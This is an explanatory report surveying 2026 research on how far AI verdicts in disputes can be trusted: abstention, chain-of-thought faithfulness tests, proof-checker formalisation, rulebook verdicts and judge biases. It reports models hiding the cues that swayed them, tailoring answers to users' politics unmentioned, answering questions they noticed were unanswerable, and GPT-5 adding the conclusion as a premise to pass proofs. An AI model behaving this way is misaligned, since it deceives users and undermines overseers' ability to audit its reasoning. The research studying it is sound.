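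Each agent went through the problems only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a long-run success rate of about 89 to nearly 100 percent. Every other agent also missed the problem that Astra missed. It asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, but was worded so loosely that the solver had to bend the rules to reach the intended answer. Without web search, Astra missed three more problems, two of which it wrongly rejected as impossible. Opus took its starting data from a related paper although the question specified different data, a mistake that could easily recur in a factual dispute.

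Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a question worth asking about it. In their experience, which they admit they cannot quantify, agents are not good at replacing a question that proves too hard with a simpler, equally interesting one.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. That is weak evidence for a general gap, and writing a research paper takes much longer than giving a verdict. Still, most public disputes are open-ended, because somebody has to define the terms and set the standard of proof before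 any calculation can start.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, hypothesise that the unevenness comes from a missing training signal. Some mental abilities shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, so a model trained on what people wrote and did would learn them poorly. Their list includes metacognition (awareness of one's own knowledge and thinking) and abductive reasoning (inference to the best explanation). Deciding whether the speed limit or the bypass lowered the death count would take both. They say that current benchmarks largely fail to measure these abilities, which also makes the hypothesis hard to test.

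### Whether reasoning training weakens abstention

Training that rewards only right answers gives a model no credit for writing "I don't know", which creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) compared reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions, even in mathematics and science, where they had received extra training. The researchers then varied how long one open model, s1.1, reasoned. Longer reasoning made it more accurate on answerable questions. But longer reasoning did not make it better at abstaining on unanswerable questions in one set of mathematics problems, and made it abstain less often in another.

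*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same weakness in seven reasoning models. Their chains of thought were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, so the models used a lot of computation on questions they should have declined to answer. The researchers compared these models with their chat versions and traced the problem to the reasoning training.

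Models often notice that something is wrong with a question. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a model may recognise in its chain of thought that a question has no answer, and answer it anyway. The researchers used a single unanswerable question to train a model to imitate a copy of itself given a two-sentence instruction to abstain. After this training, the model made the same mistake nearly ten times less often on other questions. Reasoning training therefore seems to leave models able to spot a bad question, but less likely to act on what they notice when they answer.

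Most of this research used small open models, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in leading models. Gemini 4 Carbon's low hallucination rate suggests that developers can avoid the effect. Where a product shows the chain of thought, users can check it for doubts that the verdict leaves out.

### Planting a cue

A chain of thought may leave out what really produced the verdict, even though it looks like an explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. An explanation can fail this standard even if every sentence in it is true and the verdict is right.

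To test whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones, researchers usually ask it a question, then ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Since the cue was the only change, it probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the prompt contained sample questions whose right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. The models often chose the answer in that position for the new question too and wrote detailed reasons for it. As Barez and colleagues recount, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and the explanations never mentioned the position.

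In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar experiment on reasoning models, using cues such as a statement that the answer was C. When the models followed a cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Chua and Evans, using their own cues that year, found a rate of 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 but only 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable reasoning training.

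*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged that its answer depended on the cue. Overall, 69.7 percent did, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones. Young also classified the same cases a second way, by searching for telltale phrases and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

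| Planted cue | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
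| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The row for the professor shows how much the score depends on the definition of acknowledgment. Nearly every chain mentioned the professor, which was enough for the phrase search, but only about half presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a looser definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. No single number therefore describes how faithful a model is. But by Claude Sonnet 4's count, models least often acknowledged the influence of a professor's view and of their own earlier answer, the kinds of influence most likely to appear in an ordinary argument.

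Users who see only the final answer learn even less about what influenced it. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains mentioned the cue, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young suspects that models suppress mention of the cue, but final answers are also much shorter than chains, and nobody had asked the models to list their influences.

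Planted cues can also concern moral questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) used 100 posts in which people asked an online forum whether they had behaved badly, and the forum clearly found that they had. The researchers added a sentence saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. In at least one case, this reversed the verdict of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested models in conditions closer to the way people use chatbots. In one scenario, a county board is about to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives evidence of the user's politics, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which it has to infer the user's preference. The evidence comes either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. When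 an answer took the user's side, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

In all 15 open models, the chains recorded this decision less often when the preference was implicit rather than explicit, and when it came through a tool rather than the user's message. The second gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A chatbot that searches a user's mailbox or remembers old conversations could therefore adapt its verdict to the user without mentioning it in its reasoning.

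In some cases, the model may not have mentioned the user's preference because it didn't influence the answer. Answers took the user's side in 43 to 58 percent of the cases that Gema and colleagues counted. Every scenario appeared once with each side as the user's preference, so a model that ignored the user and always took the same side would have matched the user half the time. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model had not taken a side without the cue, but a few matches could still be coincidences. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that cue tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

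### Steps that carry the answer and steps that decorate it

Cue tests compare a model's inputs with its outputs. The researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku could also compare its explanations with its internal computation, and they found cases where the two differed. Barez and colleagues recount one in which a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. Inside the network, it had started from the 4 and chosen 0.8 because that value would produce it. In another case, the model added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

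How much the written steps matter depends on the task. If researchers delete "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, the model still answers 12, because it can produce the answer without that step. On a problem that takes more serial steps than one pass allows, the model needs its intermediate results. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the chain of reasoning, observes whether they carry over into what follows, and concludes that the task's difficulty shapes the chain's causal role. Even when written steps help, their content may not be the reason. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which some models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler such as rows of dots.

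Most arguments about speed limits are easy by this measure. A model has read many of them in training and may favour one side before it starts writing. According to Barez and colleagues, the gap between stated and real reasons is especially large when a model already leans towards an answer and uses its chain of reasoning only to justify it. A model's reasoning on a physics calculation may therefore show how it got its answer better than its reasoning on a political dispute does, although the political reasoning is easier to follow.

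### Auditing a verdict by its reasons

Written reasons are useful even if they are unfaithful, because a reader can check them as arguments. If the model objects that a bypass opened in the same year, the resident can find out whether it did. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use that justification to check the diagnosis.

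Good reasons cannot show that the verdict was impartial, since the model might have written equally good ones for the other side. Researchers often overlook this. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought with the help of GPT-4o, and found that 217 relied on the chain as a true account of how the model reached its answer. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did.

Gema and colleagues measured how much reading a model's chain of thought helps detect bias toward the user's preference. They had GPT-5.6 Luna score how far each answer seemed tailored to the user. From the answers alone, Luna would score an answer that followed the user's preference above one that did not 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding the chain of thought raised that rate by only one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and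 by no detectable amount when it came through a tool.

Asking a model to disclose what influenced its answer is not a reliable remedy either. When Gema and colleagues told models to name the source of all relevant information and explain how it had shaped the answer, the gap between how openly they disclosed influences from tools and from the user's message narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message.

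A more reliable audit is to change the suspected cause and ask again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this method. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. The researchers suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled it, so they renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing what the code did. The error then occurred in only one of 30 responses. A full investigation includes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about one or two dollars. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict which changes would matter.

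The resident can do the same without special software. If the question contained the words "my neighbour wrongly claims", the resident can delete "wrongly", put each version to the model in 30 new conversations and compare the verdicts. Five of each would be too few, because random sampling alone can easily change one or two of them. The comparison can reveal only the influences that the resident thinks to vary, which may not include an email that the chatbot found on its own.

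## Handing the logic to a proof checker

A chain of thought may not show how a model reached its verdict, but a separate program can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises without relying on the model's reasoning. The model must first translate the argument from ordinary language into a formal logic, a step called formalisation. A solver, such as Z3, can then look for a contradiction by itself. A proof checker, such as Lean, instead verifies every step of a proof that a person or a model has written.

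### One argument, step by step

Suppose two heirs disagree about whether Clara signed a deed in London on 3 May. One argues that nobody who was in Paris all day on 3 May signed the deed in London that day, that Clara was in Paris all day, and that she therefore did not sign it.

The model first isolates the claims, which here are two premises and a conclusion, and leaves out any remarks about Clara's character. It then chooses symbols: $P(x)$ for "x was in Paris all day on 3 May", $S(x)$ for "x signed the deed in London that day" and $c$ for Clara. With these it writes the argument as

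$$\forall x\,\bigl(P(x)\to\neg S(x)\bigr),\qquad P(c),\qquad \text{therefore}\quad \neg S(c)$$

A solver tests the inference by adding $S(c)$, the opposite of the conclusion, to the two premises and looking for a situation in which all three statements are true. None exists, because the first premise, applied to Clara, becomes "if $P(c)$, then not $S(c)$", and the second premise gives $P(c)$. The conclusion therefore follows.

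*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to define three verdicts. A conclusion follows if the premises and its negation cannot all be true, and the premises contradict it if they and the conclusion cannot all be true. If both combinations are possible, the verdict is "neutral". The system should also check that the premises are consistent, because contradictory premises imply every conclusion, including both that Clara signed and that she did not.

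In Lean, the same argument looks like this:

```
axiom Person : Type
axiom Clara : Person
axiom InParisAllDay : Person → Prop
axiom SignedInLondon : Person → Prop
axiom rule : ∀ x, InParisAllDay x → ¬ SignedInLondon x
axiom alibi : InParisAllDay Clara
theorem did_not_sign : ¬ SignedInLondon Clara := rule Clara alibi
```

The first four lines introduce the symbols, and the next two state the premises. Lean accepts an axiom without proof. The last line states the conclusion before the `:=` and proves it afterwards by applying the rule to Clara and her alibi. Lean confirms that the proof gives the stated conclusion.

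Finally, the model puts the result back into ordinary language. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) calls this step narration and points out that the program's guarantee covers the formula but not the sentence the user reads. For example, the model might write "Clara did not sign" when the program has shown only that, if both premises are true, Clara did not sign the deed in London.

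The heirs can now stop arguing about the logic, but they still have to find out whether Clara was in Paris all day. Lean cannot help with that, though hotel records or a witness may. Lean also cannot settle a philosophical dispute in which people reject each other's premises.

### A correct proof of the wrong claim

Suppose the only evidence is a receipt from a Paris restaurant, printed at nine in the evening. The model mistakenly uses one symbol, `InParis`, both for being in Paris all day and for being there at some point that day. The code has the same structure as before, so Lean accepts it. But the receipt is an alibi only if the rule means that nobody who was in Paris at any time on 3 May signed the deed in London. The heir never argued that, and it may be false, since Clara could have signed in the morning and then taken a train. Lean cannot detect the change in meaning because it does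 not interpret the symbols' names.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, found mistranslations when they had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove the answers. In one problem, a premise stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The inference needs a rule connecting the games to their host city. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise into the same formula as the conclusion, which made the proof trivial, and Lean accepted it. The expected answer was "true", so a test of accuracy alone would have counted this as a success. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The researchers used a second language model to check translations, but it missed both errors.

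Even so, when the models wrote the translation and the proof together, 94 to 98 percent of their definite verdicts were right. Kim and colleagues found no evidence that the models systematically distorted translations to make proofs succeed.

The models did worse when they had to settle on a translation first and prove the conclusion afterwards. Only about 70 to 91 percent of their definite verdicts were right. GPT-5 added premises at the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 additions that the researchers classified, the new premise was the conclusion itself. A simple comparison of the code before and after the proof stage reveals these additions, but not premises that the model mistranslated at the start.

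### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

The method works best in mathematics, where people agree on the premises and the important terms already have exact definitions. A leading example is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in the late 2000s. It concerns polynomials in many variables, each of which is 0 or 1, where the value of the polynomial always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable is the average squared change in that value when the variable flips:

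$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(p)=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\bigl(p(x)-p(x^{(i)})\bigr)^2\right]$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the input $x$ with its $i$-th variable flipped. According to the conjecture, if the polynomial's value varies by more than a negligible amount, at least one variable has a substantial influence. The lower bound on that influence does not depend on the number of variables. It may shrink as the polynomial's degree $d$ grows, but no faster than a fixed power of $1/d$.

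This matters for quantum computing because a quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" after $T$ looks at its input is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most $2T$. An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by reading the most influential bit, then the next, until the remaining bits barely affect it. A quantum computer therefore cannot need exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one to answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs.

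In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* reports that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein withdrew an earlier proof after another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. Lean checks every step, so it would not have accepted a proof with such a flaw.

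The certificate does not prevent people from misreporting the theorem. After the announcement, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one type of quantum speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. The theorem does not affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, for example.

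A proof can also have a certificate before anyone understands it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, some with Lean certificates. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

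Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original one. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a Lean project can compile even when its central theorem is weaker than the one in the paper it formalizes, or depends on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

### How often the translation is faithful

In mathematics, recent systems usually translate statements correctly. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translated 494 items from 20 research papers and proved them all in Lean. Four experts in the field compared the formal statements with the papers and judged 473 of them, or 95.7 percent, faithful. The other 21 had complete proofs that Lean accepted, so only the comparison with the papers revealed the errors. Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translations of 227 textbook statements, and Lean showed that a majority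 of the reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful ones.

Ordinary sentences are harder, partly because many have more than one correct translation. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gives the example "Every student read a book", which can mean that each student read some book or other, or that they all read the same book. The paper cites an audit that found this kind of ambiguity in up to 48 percent of sentences in collections used for such tests.

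Clark and Katz tested three small open models, which are much weaker than the leading ones. On three sets of simple sentences, 66 to 74 percent of the translations matched the reference. On sentences built to contain seven to ten predicates, only 23 percent did. Of the 3,000 translations of these longer sentences, 1,288 were not usable formulas and would produce an error message. Another 1,020 were usable but did not match the reference. A solver would accept these without an error, though a few may have been legitimate alternative readings.

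To fix this, they derive the possible readings of each sentence with a hand-built grammar of English, and accept a translation only if it is logically equivalent to one of those readings. When every sentence in a problem passed this check, the final answer was always right. But every sentence passed in only 26, 57 and 70 percent of the problems in the three simple sets.

Another difficulty is that real documents leave assumptions unstated. Wang and colleagues tested five models on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Most people would conclude that the agreement covers spoken information. In strict logic, that conclusion needs a further premise that speaking is a way of disclosing information. The researchers relabelled several hundred examples by this standard and changed 89 verdicts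 from "follows" or "contradicted" to "neutral".

The table compares each model's accuracy under the strict standard when it judged the clauses directly, when Z3 ran on its translation, and when the model predicted what Z3 would find. Answering "neutral" every time would have scored 48 percent.

| Model | Direct verdict | Z3 on the model's translation | Model's own report of the solver's result |
|---|---|---|---|
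| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 64.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 58.6% |

The solver helped only Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model whose code could always be made to run. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 23.6 percent of the translations were still unusable after three repair attempts, and these failures accounted for over 40 percent of its errors.

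The results in the last column look better than those in the middle one, but they lack the guarantee. All five models sometimes reported that a conclusion followed or was contradicted when Z3, run on the same translation, returned "neutral". This happened in 15 percent of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in 29 percent with Qwen2.5-72B, excluding Qwen's unusable code. A user who wants a checked inference therefore needs to make sure the solver has run.

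### Disputes with a rulebook

Some disputes are already mostly formalised, because a rulebook lists the questions to ask and the verdict that follows from each set of answers. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, uses such rules to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial may have biased its result. Under its RoB 2 tool, reviewers answer 22 questions in five domains, such as missing data. They can answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and they skip questions that do not apply. A decision map turns the answers into a proposed verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each domain. The overall verdict is generally the worst domain verdict.

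*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used these rules to build a benchmark called LogiMed-RoB. Its RoB 2 section contains 626 expert assessments of results from 201 trials. Ten models answered the questions and gave a direct verdict for each domain. A program then applied the decision map to each model's answers to produce a second verdict, which the researchers could compare with the model's direct verdict and with the experts'.

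The models often contradicted their own answers. The direct verdict matched the rule-based one in 88 percent of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model, and in 51 percent for Qwen3 32B. Only 45 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's assessments, and none of Llama 3.3 70B's, were consistent all the way from the first question to the overall verdict.

The rules helped most clearly in domain 2, which covers deviations from the intended treatment. Its questions include whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, whether the trial itself caused departures from the planned treatment, and whether the analysis was appropriate. The table counts the domain 2 cases in which exactly one of the two verdicts matched the experts'.

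| Model | Only the direct verdict was right | Only the rule-based verdict was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 91 | 196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 163 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69 | 189 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 163 | 102 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91 | 318 |
| All ten models | 1,224 | 2,019 |

The rule-based verdict was right more often for all ten models except DeepSeek-V3.2. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the domain's complicated decision map, which requires several conditional steps.

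The study does not show that rules help in every domain. Direct verdicts do better than rule-based ones for most models in its counts for all five domains together, but worse in its separate accuracy figures. The two sets of figures agree more closely on domain 2, where the same method does better in both sets for six of the eight models they share.

Applying the rules correctly also cannot fix a wrong answer to one of the questions. In the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rule-based verdicts in domain 2 matched the experts' 68 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for its direct verdicts. About a third still did not match, though in some of these cases the experts may have departed from the verdict that the map proposed.

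The same approach could work for a dispute over whether an airline owes a passenger compensation. The passenger can ask the model to answer each question in the rules separately and quote the evidence for each answer. The passenger can then use a short program or a flowchart to work out the verdict from those answers. If the model gives a different verdict when asked directly, the passenger knows something is wrong and can check the answers one by one. This is harder when the rules require judgement. Even domain 2 includes the question of whether an inappropriate analysis could have had a "substantial" impact on the result, and the decision map does not define "substantial".

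## How order, source and pressure sway the verdict

Most disputes have no rulebook, so a model has to weigh the two sides' texts directly. Developers use models this way on a large scale, mainly to compare the answers of other models, and researchers call this LLM-as-a-judge. A model can score one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, it reads two answers together and picks the better one. A resident requests a pairwise comparison when they paste in two accounts of the speed limit and ask which is right.

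A model's verdict should not depend on things like which account comes first. To test whether it does, researchers change one such factor, keep everything else the same and ask again.

| Influence | Test |
|---|---|
| Order | Swap the two texts |
| Length | Pad one text with words that add nothing |
| Confident tone | Reword a text to sound more or less certain, with the same evidence |
| The judge's own writing | Hide the authors, and compare the judge's ranking of its own text with other judges' rankings of it |
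| Stated author | Change the name or description of the author |

Most of these tests need no answer key. If swapping the order of two texts changes the winner, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, whichever text is better. But a judge that always prefers the worse text would pass the order test.

### Which text comes first

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. A judge that chose at random would reverse its verdict on about 50 percent of pairs when the order was swapped. The actual rates ranged from 24 percent for GPT-OSS-120b to 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

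Whether a judge favoured the first or second summary depended on where the article appeared in the prompt. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first, even after the two were swapped, 52 times as often as it chose whichever came second. When the article came after them, it favoured the second summary by a factor of 3.6. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

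Zarei and colleagues suggest that models choose by position when they can't tell which text is better. They made all the summaries nearly the same length, and most pairs were close to paraphrases, so a dispute with a clear winner should produce fewer reversals. But the evidence is indirect, because the pairs that caused reversals were hardly more similar than the others.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. They used MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, and showed each pair in both orders. Their measure of position bias is $|P(A)-0.5|$, where $P(A)$ is the share of verdicts that go to whichever answer comes first. Suppose a judge never declares a tie, picks the first position in both orders for a share $f$ of the pairs, and picks the second position in both orders for a share $s$. On all other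 pairs, it picks the same answer both times, which adds equally to both positions. The measure then works out as

$$|P(A)-0.5| = \frac{|f-s|}{2}$$

Doubling the measure therefore gives the minimum share of pairs on which the judge reversed its verdict. The true share can be much larger, because reversals that favour the first position cancel out those that favour the second. The table shows eight of the judges and their accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers.

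| Judge | Position bias | Smallest possible share of reversals | Accuracy on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 7.6% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 16.6% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 18.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 25.0% | 80.4% |
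| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 38.4% | 64.5% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most biased judges, but also among the most repeatable. When Norman and colleagues asked them the same questions again, both almost always repeated their verdicts, with a reliability above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Asking an identical question twice can't reveal a bias toward the first position, because the bias affects both verdicts in the same way.

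The bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5's bias score on MT-Bench was a modest 0.041. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs, and on 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave conflicting verdicts on only 142. A model's published score is therefore not a reliable guide to its bias in a particular dispute, and checking for that bias requires swapping the order there.

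The simplest remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and accept a verdict only if the two answers agree. In Zarei and colleagues' data, the verdicts that passed this filter were coherent. Among sets of three summaries in which the judge had picked a consistent winner for every pair, at most 1.7 percent contained a cycle, where the first summary beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. But for the judges with the strongest order bias, only 117 to 161 of 800 sets passed the filter.

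Order-related disagreements fell by 44 to 65 percent for every judge and layout when the judge could answer "equal" and had to assess each criterion before its verdict. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), order swapping lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on deliberately misleading items. One possible reason is that conflicting verdicts from the two orders become ties, which count as wrong when one answer is better. In a live dispute, a tie may be the more useful result because it shows the user that the model has no stable preference.

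### Length and tone

When Zarei and colleagues let the summaries vary in length, the longer one won 74 percent of comparisons, though it was only about 13 or 14 words longer on average. When they forced all summaries to a set length, the gap fell to about one word, and the longer summary won 57 percent. Not all of that change is bias, since a few extra words in a short summary may add a fact that the other lacks.

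*Judging the Judges* tested whether judges prefer longer answers for their length or for their content. When one version was padded with extra words, three of five judges preferred it, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. When the shorter version was missing part of the content, all five chose the complete one 88 to 100 percent of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. Researchers in 2023 had reported a much stronger effect, but it is no longer safe to assume that judges generally prefer long answers.

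Length can also count against a correct answer. Reward models are judges whose scores developers use to train other models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test of five reward models that had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. Rewriting the right solution at two to three times its length made four of the five choose it less often. For one of the four, the rate fell from 81.2 to 56.2 percent. For the fifth model, a DeBERTa model, it rose from 49.5 to 83.7 percent.

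There is less evidence on tone. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* reports that medical models are more likely to pass on a false claim when it comes in an authoritative voice from a normally trustworthy source, such as a physician's note, than when it comes from a social media comment. This comparison changes both tone and source. A doctor's note is usually better evidence than an anonymous comment, so some of the difference is reasonable. To isolate tone, a tester would have to keep the source the same and change only phrases such as "clearly" and "I think".

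### Judging its own writing

A judge that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Researchers can separate these possibilities by using questions with checkable answers or by asking outside judges about the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses the second method. On medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, even when it could not see who had written each answer. Showing the judges the writers' names reduced the effect by only about 8 percent, so hiding the names offers little protection.

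Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a cue by having ten models choose sets of story constraints from a shared pool and then rate one another's choices. When the judges weren't told which model had made each choice, they no longer favoured their own. When the choices were labelled, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them.

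Together, these results suggest that a model favours its own answers partly because of how they read. The medical result could also have another explanation. A model that rates one drug as the best treatment will recommend it when answering and approve of it when judging, and changing the style of the answers would not remove that preference. In either case, a user who asks a chatbot to compare its own earlier answer with someone else's argument should expect some favouritism, even if the words "your answer" are deleted.

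A judge from another developer avoids direct self-preference, but it may not be neutral. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. Self-preference is not universal, however. GPT-OSS-120b, the only model that Zarei and colleagues used as both writer and judge, showed no overall preference for its own summaries.

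### The same text by a different author

The source of a factual claim can be legitimate evidence about whether it is true. A coroner's count of road deaths deserves more weight than a stranger's guess. But an argument for a policy is equally good or bad whoever makes it.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, changed only the stated author of the statements that models judged. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and *Science Advances* published it that November. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, health care and the sovereignty of Taiwan, for a total of 4,800 statements. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 100 percent under ten conditions, which gave 192,000 ratings.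 In one condition the prompt named no author. In the other nine it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models.

When no author was named, average agreement was above 90 percent for nearly all combinations of writer and judge. Attributing the text to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models, most on international politics. The table shows the change in agreement compared with naming no author.

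| Judge | "A person from China", international politics | "An LLM", all topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points | −0.5 |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 | −0.3 |
| Mistral | −4.5 (not significant) | −0.9 |
| o3-mini | −2.6 | +0.6 |

Describing the author as Chinese lowered a model's average score across all topics by at most 6.2 points, the drop for DeepSeek Reasoner. But some individual scores reversed completely. DeepSeek scored a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when the author was "a person from China". Grok 2 scored a case for universal public health care at 95 percent when it came from "a person" and 0 percent when it came from "a person from the USA".

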